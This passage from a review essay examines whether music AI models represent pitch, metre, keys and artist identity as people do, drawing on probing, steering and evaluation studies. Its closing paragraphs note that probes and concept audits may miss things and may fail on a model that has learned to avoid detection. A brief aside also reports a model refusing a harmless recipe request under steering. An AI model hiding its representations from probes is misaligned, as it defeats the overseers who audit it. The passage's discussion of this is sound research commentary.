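| Beat This! | as released, then Carnatic | 90.3 | 66.8 |

Before any Carnatic training, both networks found many of the beats but few of the cycles. For comparison, Beat This! scores 78.3 for first beats on a standard Western collection. The gap is probably due to its training data. *Explore This! Beat and Downbeat Tracking From a Learned Tatum Grid* (Kihlborg, Holzapfel and Schlüter, 2026) reports that 85% of the training pieces are in 4/4 time and another 9.6% are in 3/4. Western music also tends to change chords on the first beat, a cue that Carnatic music lacks because it does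 not use harmony.

Training on about 70 recordings more than doubled Beat This!'s score for first beats, so much of its initial failure came from a lack of examples. The small network did better when trained only on Carnatic music than when trained first on Western music. Prabhu suspects that the network trained first on Western music needed longer retraining, but the Western training evidently gave it no great advantage.

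The results for individual talas suggest that unusual numbers of beats are not the main difficulty. After training, both networks found beats most accurately in misra chapu, which has a cycle of seven (94.2 and 95.6), and less accurately in adi tala, which has the more familiar eight (86.6 and 77.8). Prabhu attributes this to how freely musicians vary the groupings in popular talas, as in the pattern of 7, 7, 4, 6 and 8. Even after retraining, Beat This! reached only 49.3% of a perfect score for finding the first beat of adi tala.

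Retraining helped less in the tagging study. It usually raised scores by one or two points, and it slightly lowered the smaller MERT model's score on makam. But it changed only the last layers, where it may be hard to restore a distinction lost in an earlier layer.

### Inputs with too few pitches and bars with too few beats

Training on more recordings cannot help a model distinguish scales if its input leaves out the pitch differences between them. Aria reads notes as piano keys, so it would receive E half-flat as either E flat or E, however much Arab music it trained on. Sound-based models avoid this limit, but most start from a spectrogram, whose frequency bands may be too wide to separate quarter tones.

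*Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations* (Chauhan and Pundhir, 2026) changed only the frequency bands of a network's input spectrogram. The mel spectrogram had 40 bands, spaced about 75 Hz apart near 440 Hz, where a quarter tone is about 13 Hz. The constant-Q spectrogram had 84 bands, one for each semitone over seven octaves. A pitch between two bands can still show up as energy in both.

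| Measure | Mel | Constant-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising semitones | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| Recognising quarter tones | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Classifying Western music | 72.4 | 72.9 |
| Classifying non-Western music | 56.7 | 65.3 |

The change helped quarter tones much more than semitones and halved the gap between Western and non-Western music. Part of the benefit could come from having twice as many bands. But the spacing also matters, because a third input, with only 32 bands spaced according to a different model of hearing, also raised the non-Western score, to 62.8. Beat This! uses 128 mel bands, so the figures for 40 bands probably exaggerate the problem for current models.

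Labels and output rules can be just as restrictive. The statistical step that Prabhu used with the small network normally allows only three or four beats per bar, so it can't describe misra chapu correctly. He changed the options to three, five, seven and eight, but the scores don't show how much this change alone helped.

Kihlborg and colleagues built a more flexible tracker that first finds a fast, regular pulse and then groups it into beats and bars. It allows up to four pulses per beat and seven beats per bar, so it can represent the eight beats of adi tala only as shorter groups. These limits give (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 280 possible positions, and the network estimates a probability for each. The tracker followed bars more consistently than Beat This!, especially in pieces that change metre, but still trailed the best systems that include a statistical step.

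### Tests built on Western categories

A model can also fail because the test has no correct answer for the music it was given. SynTheory, for example, has no label for E half-flat, so a model that represented that note perfectly would score no higher for it. Kihlborg and colleagues point out a similar flaw in a common measure of beat tracking. The measure accepts a pulse twice as fast as the correct one but not three times as fast, because its designers had groups of two and four in mind.

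The gap that Chauhan and Pundhir measured also depends on the choice of tasks. The network had to recognise genres such as rock in Western music, but modal categories such as ragas and makams in the other traditions, which requires much finer distinctions of pitch. Comparing recognition of Western keys with recognition of makams would be a better test of the effect of culture.

Retraining a model cannot fix such a test, and may only train the model to reproduce the test's assumptions. Prabhu's labels, for instance, mark evenly spaced beats in all talas, including those where people may tap unevenly. The remedy is to collect judgements from listeners. When Botticelli-Wells and colleagues compared their tappers with experts' labels, the tappers chose half the experts' speed in nine of 180 excerpts. Listeners rated the tappers' version higher in all nine, so it would be hard to justify marking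 a beat tracker wrong for making the same choice.

Theory from the tradition itself is not always a reliable standard either. A test that required exactly 150 cents for every half-flat note would penalize the Iraqi and Tunisian musicians in Bozkurt's recordings. His dataset is a better starting point because it has pitch measurements for 333 recordings and marks the tonic in 64. Researchers could train a probe on recordings from Egypt to predict the measured distance above the tonic from MuQ's activations, then test it on recordings from Iraq. They could also repeat Lin and Xia's search on maqam recordings with quarter-tone shifts, to see whether any feature responds to E half-flat but not to the notes on either side.

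## What a mismatch would mean for design, evaluation and safety

A difference between a model's concepts and people's could matter to musicians who want to control the model, researchers who score its output, engineers who design the next one and auditors who check what it has learned. Some of these consequences have been *shown* in experiments on music models. Others are only *plausible*, because experiments support part of the claim, or *conjectured*, because they rest on argument alone.

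### Sliders for notes, keys and tempo

A slider labelled "key" works only if some change to the model's activations alters the key and little else. Steering in Aria came close to this for parallel keys. Zhao and colleagues tried to build such sliders in the large version of MusicGen for all seven SynTheory concepts.

Their method, recursive feature machines, starts with a probe that predicts, for example, whether a clip contains the note C. For each clip i, they calculate the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. They then combine the gradients of all n clips:

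M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The leading eigenvector of M is the direction to which the probe is most sensitive. The researchers stretch the activations along the sensitive directions, refit the probe and repeat. During generation, they add the final direction q to a layer's activation h:

h′ = h + ηq

Here η is the slider setting. The researchers pushed harder in layers where the probe was more accurate, and they pushed at only a random 30% of the time steps, which reduced audible artefacts.

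They generated 250 clips for every possible answer and used a second set of probes to judge whether each clip had the requested property. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The third column shows how well these probes recognise the concept in SynTheory's own clips.

| Concept | Chance | SynTheory clips | Text request only | Weakest steering | Strongest steering | Text and strongest steering |
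|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 8.3 | 85.0 | 43.6 | 23.1 | 82.4 | 95.2 |
| Chords | 25.0 | 98.4 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Intervals | 8.3 | 97.5 | 10.4 | 12.1 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Scales | 14.3 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 23.0 |
| Progressions | 5.3 | 94.3 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 11.4 | 12.9 |
| Time signatures | 12.5 | 90.0 | 13.9 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 26.7 |

Only the slider for notes worked well. Scales were almost perfectly decodable, but steering towards a scale worked barely better than chance. This may be partly because the probes used to judge the output were trained on isolated synthetic scales and might not detect a Dorian scale in a full song. For chords, however, separate chord-recognition software gave a similar result, with success rising only from 24.4% to 35.0%. These results show that a concept can be decodable from a music model without giving users a working control, at least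 with this method.

The probes used to judge the results also read MusicGen's activations, so measuring the sound itself is a better check. By that measure, the requested note was the strongest pitch class in 66.5% of clips, compared with 82.4% according to the probes. For tempo, Zhao and colleagues counted note onsets, which rose from 18.7 per second at the slider's slowest setting to 31.7 at its fastest. Text prompts for slow and fast music gave 25.0 and 30.6. Onsets would also rise if the slider added notes without speeding up the beat.

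Stronger steering made the music fit its text description less well. With directions learned from real recordings, success at producing a requested key rose from 14.8% to 61.9%, but the CLAP score, which measures fit to the text, fell from 0.315 to 0.247. Unsteered music scored 0.332. When two concepts were steered at once, success for notes reached 92%, but the CLAP score dropped to 0.133. Twelve listeners preferred moderately steered clips, with average ratings rising from 57.1 to 72.9 for notes and from 59.7 to 73.5 for chords. They rated sound quality and how well the clip followed the request together, so it is hard to tell which improved.

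In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate music by starting from noise and removing it in steps. They gave a model pairs of descriptions that differed in one respect, such as a female or male voice, and replaced the text information from one with that from the other, one layer at a time. In the song generator ACE-Step, two of the 24 layers that receive the text accounted for most of the effect. They then built nine sliders, including ones for piano, tempo, mood and vocal gender, but none for harmony.

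The researchers reported no success rates. Their main score is the area under a curve that plots the gain in the target quality against how much of the original track survives. Steering in the two layers scored 0.104, compared with 0.075 for the same method in all layers and 0.084 for switching to a new text description partway through generation. Thirty-two listeners rated how well several methods introduced piano, female vocals or a different tempo without spoiling the original. The two-layer method scored highest, at 3.32 out of 5. An automatic score for recording quality changed by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale. However, the researchers allowed a slider at full strength to change the track about as much as a new description would, so a full-strength edit is not small.

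The mood slider's label goes beyond the evidence for it. As the researchers moved the slider, the music's similarity to "a cheerful track" rose almost exactly in step with the brightness of the sound (correlation 0.998), which they take as evidence that the similarity score measures something real. But the correlation is between averages at each slider setting, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate strongly. A slider that only made the timbre brighter would pass this test, and the listeners did not rate mood.

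### Quality scores that depend on another network

Researchers often score a generator with the Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones inside a third network. *Accompaniment Prompt Adherence* (2025) gives the formula:

FAD = ‖μ_r − μ_c‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_c − 2(Σ_rΣ_c)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_c are the average embeddings of the real and generated clips, Σ_r and Σ_c describe how the embeddings vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If an embedding were a single number, the distance would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If that number measured loudness, generated clips with the same average and spread of loudness as the real clips would get a perfect score of 0, even if every chord were wrong.

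How well the score matches listeners' preferences therefore depends on the network. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) collected 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people, who heard ten-second clips from 12 generators. Half of the questions asked which clip they preferred. The published results can be used to count how often the distance ranks two generators in the same order as listeners do. Listeners rated two of the generators equally, which leaves 65 of the 66 possible pairs.

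| Network that supplies the embeddings | Pairs in the listeners' order |
|---|---|
| CLAP, trained on music and other sounds | 56 of 65 |
| CLAP, general audio version | 51 of 65 |
| PANNs, a sound classifier | 47 of 65 |
| VGGish, an older sound classifier | 42 of 65 |
| EnCodec, an audio codec | 42 of 65 |

VGGish, long the usual choice of embedding model, does even worse on another collection of human preferences. *MuQ-Eval* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.14 for it there, which means that about 57% of pairs are in the right order, while guessing would get about half right. The MAUVE Audio Divergence, a newer measure that uses embeddings from MERT, reaches 0.62, or about 81%. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), which introduced this measure, found that MusicGen's embeddings also performed well but rejected them to avoid judging generators with another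 generator.

A score can thus favour music that listeners like less, but mismatched musical concepts are only a plausible reason. The newer measure replaced the formula as well as the network, and *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) points out that scores also vary with the real music chosen for comparison. Poor sound quality could also explain many of the listeners' preferences, even if the network's concepts of harmony and rhythm matched theirs.

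Training a network on human ratings doesn't guarantee that its scores will match listeners' preferences. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (2025) tested Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics on 2,515 pairs of generated clips and found only a weak correlation between its scores and listeners' choices. Staniszewski and colleagues used the same tool to check that steering had not harmed recording quality.

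### Building in knowledge of dissonance

Engineers can let a model find its own representations or give it some human knowledge from the start. *Beyond Frequency* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with the Dissonance Spectrum, a picture of a sound that marks which frequencies clash.

For any two frequencies, their method looks for a simple fraction p/q within 1% of the ratio between them, and defines the dissonance as log₂(pq). Notes a fifth apart have a ratio close to 2/3, which gives log₂6, or 2.6. A major third is close to 4/5 and gives 4.3, while a semitone is close to 15/16 and gives 7.9. Octaves count as the same note and have no dissonance. The method rescales these values to a maximum of 1 and calculates a total for each frequency band k of a constant-Q spectrogram:

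d_k = (1/K) Σ x_k x_l D(p_l − p_k)

The sum runs over all K bands, indexed by l. Here x is the strength of a band, p is its pitch, and D is the rescaled dissonance. A band gets a high value if it is loud and clashes with other loud bands.

Wang and colleagues added this picture to two existing systems, one that answers questions about music and one that predicts the emotions listeners report. As controls, they fed either random numbers or the ordinary constant-Q spectrogram into the same extra network. Each figure is an average over six training runs.

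| Extra input | Similarity to reference answers | Variance in emotion ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8952 | 0.6473 |
| Random numbers | 0.8950 | 0.6467 |
| Constant-Q spectrogram | 0.8996 | 0.6542 |
| Dissonance Spectrum | 0.9024 | 0.6589 |

The gains are small, and the ordinary spectrogram alone produced about 60% of each gain. The Dissonance Spectrum improved on the unmodified system in all six runs, but the improvement is not significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.094 in a conservative test that corrects for the three comparisons). Answers also score higher on the first measure when they resemble the reference text, whether or not they are correct.

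It is debatable how much of the added knowledge is perceptual. The ranking of intervals broadly agrees with older listening studies. For chords and scales, Wang and colleagues compared their method with rankings derived from theory and ran no new listening test. The method also assumes octave equivalence, which the Tsimane' did not show when singing, so it could strengthen a Western bias already in the training data.

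The extra input modestly helped these two systems, and the information about dissonance plausibly contributed. Wang and colleagues did not examine the activations, so it is conjecture that such inputs would make a model's internal concepts more human. There is reason for doubt, because MERT learned to predict a spectrogram with a clear octave structure and still showed no octave equivalence internally.

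### Artist identity in the lyrics

A developer might check a song generator for a list of concepts such as genre, instrument and tempo, and block requests that name an artist. These checks would miss what Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) found in *Ghost in the Encoder* when they tested whether the activations of ACE-Step 1.5, a model that turns lyrics into songs, reveal whose lyrics it has received.

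The researchers collected 20 popular songs by each of 100 artists in five genres and replaced any mention of an artist's own name with similar-sounding text. They gave ACE-Step only the lyrics, averaged its activations over each song, and trained a linear probe to identify the artist from these averages. They tested the probe on songs left out of training.

| Where the probe looked | Artist identified |
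|---|---|
| Guessing | 1.0% |
| Weighted word counts, without ACE-Step | 8.5% |
| Word embeddings before the lyric encoder | 15.3% |
| Output of the lyric encoder | 34.4% |
| Point where the lyrics enter the sound generator | 29.2% |
| Generated audio | 10.9% |
| Original recordings | 44.9% |

The probe used MuQ-MuLan embeddings for the last two rows. Genre explains only part of the result. Among 20 artists of the same genre, the accuracy of the probe on the lyric encoder ranged from 33.8% (country) to 58.5% (hip-hop), compared with 5% for guessing. In hip-hop, word counts alone reached 40.3%, so those artists differ a lot in vocabulary.

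Vohra and colleagues show that artist identity can be decoded from ACE-Step. They also conclude that the model acquired this signal in training, which is plausible, but their baselines are weak because word counts and embeddings of individual words do not capture phrasing, rhyme or subject matter. A general language model that processes whole lyrics might identify the artists just as well without any training on audio. Testing ACE-Step on lyrics the same artists wrote after its training would help to distinguish recognition of a writing style from memory of particular songs.

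It is less certain that the generated music imitates the artist. The researchers argue that MuQ-MuLan never received the lyrics, so the clues to the artist must be in the sound. But ACE-Step sings the lyrics, so a probe could pick up how densely the words are packed or which speech sounds recur. Generating instrumental versions, or changing the words while keeping each song's melody and voice, would reduce this problem if done before probing. Nobody has altered the artist signal to see whether the song changes, so its effect on the song is still conjecture.

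A safeguard that checks only for an artist's style could miss a copied composition. When ACE-Step's language model first wrote a description from the lyrics, artists became slightly harder to identify in the audio (10.1%). But a network that recognises cover versions ranked the original recording among its ten best matches, out of 2,000, for 5.5% of songs, compared with 2.2% without the description and 0.5% by chance.

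Artist identity is an ordinary human category, and Vohra and colleagues found it with a labelled probe. Their result shows that a list of concepts can be incomplete, but it provides no evidence that the model has concepts people have no words for.

### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes that stronger argument. It starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. If researchers call a unit in a network "sentiment", they tend to assume that it matches the human idea and overlook the differences. A new word would remind them that the meaning is still unknown, and would be easier to combine with other words than a long description.

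Researchers have proposed adding an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it, using pairs of better and worse answers. In one trial, they trained a word to stand for answers that the model itself rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not" this word, the model refused, apparently because it rated refusals low. Across 50 answers of each kind, however, its average rating fell only from 3.8 to 3.2 out of 5.

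*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a mismatch. The team trained an invented word to make the model Gemma give one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", a word English speakers would not use to ask for brevity. Yet asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also worked on a different model, Gemini. The same check would suit the unnamed features in MusicGen. If a proposed description of a feature is right, adding it to the text request should change the music in the same way as steering with the feature.

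Critics can reply that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express anything a new word can. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be true in principle but consider such descriptions too cumbersome. The MusicGen examples support the critics so far, since a few English words were enough to describe each one.

Chess provides the best evidence that people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) took concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its activations for directions associated with its plans, then kept those that contained information absent from human games and that a second network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles.

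| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage. Together, the players answered 13 of 52 correctly before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth player's gain was one puzzle. There was no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so the players may also have improved by learning its general style. For one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards.

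The chess study makes it plausible that experts can learn new concepts. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, so the study doesn't show that experts need new words for these concepts. Music has no equivalent of winning a game, so an unfamiliar musical concept could be learnable but useless. Researchers could still find out whether listeners can learn one of MusicGen's unnamed features by training them with feedback to sort clips by it, then testing them on new clips.

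### Reasons to worry less

Music theory and listeners' perception can differ, for example on whether A minor or C minor is closer to C major, so whether a model's mismatch with theory is a defect depends on its use. Software that labels chords for students has to follow theory, while a recommendation system should follow what listeners perceive.

A model can also behave as people do while representing music differently, just as guitar tablature and staff notation encode the same tune differently. MuQ marks the key when the subdominant sounds, but the tonic can be worked out from that. The representation may not matter to someone who only wants good music from a text request, but it matters more to someone who wants to steer the model, because steering acts on the representation. A model that behaves as people do on familiar music may still differ from them on unusual inputs. Auditory networks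 that recognised speech well, for example, also accepted noise-like sounds that people could not understand.

The stakes are lowest in the music itself, because a wrong chord rarely endangers anyone and a listener can reject the result. The main exceptions are harms to other people's interests, such as copying a song or imitating an artist without permission. These risks call for tests of the output and the training data as well as of internal concepts, because a song can infringe on someone's rights even if no probe finds a representation of the artist in the model.

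### From music to other AI systems

The limits of these methods matter beyond music, because researchers also use probes, sparse autoencoders and steering on language models. A probe could detect dangerous intentions without giving researchers a way to change them, as happened with the probe for scales. An automatic judge can miss whatever its own network ignores, and an audit based on a fixed list of concepts can overlook one that nobody thought to include. These are warnings, and the success rates from music don't show how often each problem would occur in other systems.

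Music is also unusually easy to test. Researchers can generate the same chord on 92 instruments and know the right label every time, but they have no comparable way to produce thousands of examples of honesty that differ only in irrelevant details. People can hear a bad ending within seconds, while a subtle flaw in a program or in medical advice may go unnoticed for much longer. Checks on a model's internal concepts can therefore contribute more in programming and medicine, although they are harder to validate there.

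Finally, none of the music experiments involved a model with an incentive to hide what it represents. Probes can find the key in Aria and the artist in ACE-Step, but these results cannot show whether similar probes would be reliable on a system that had learned to avoid detection.
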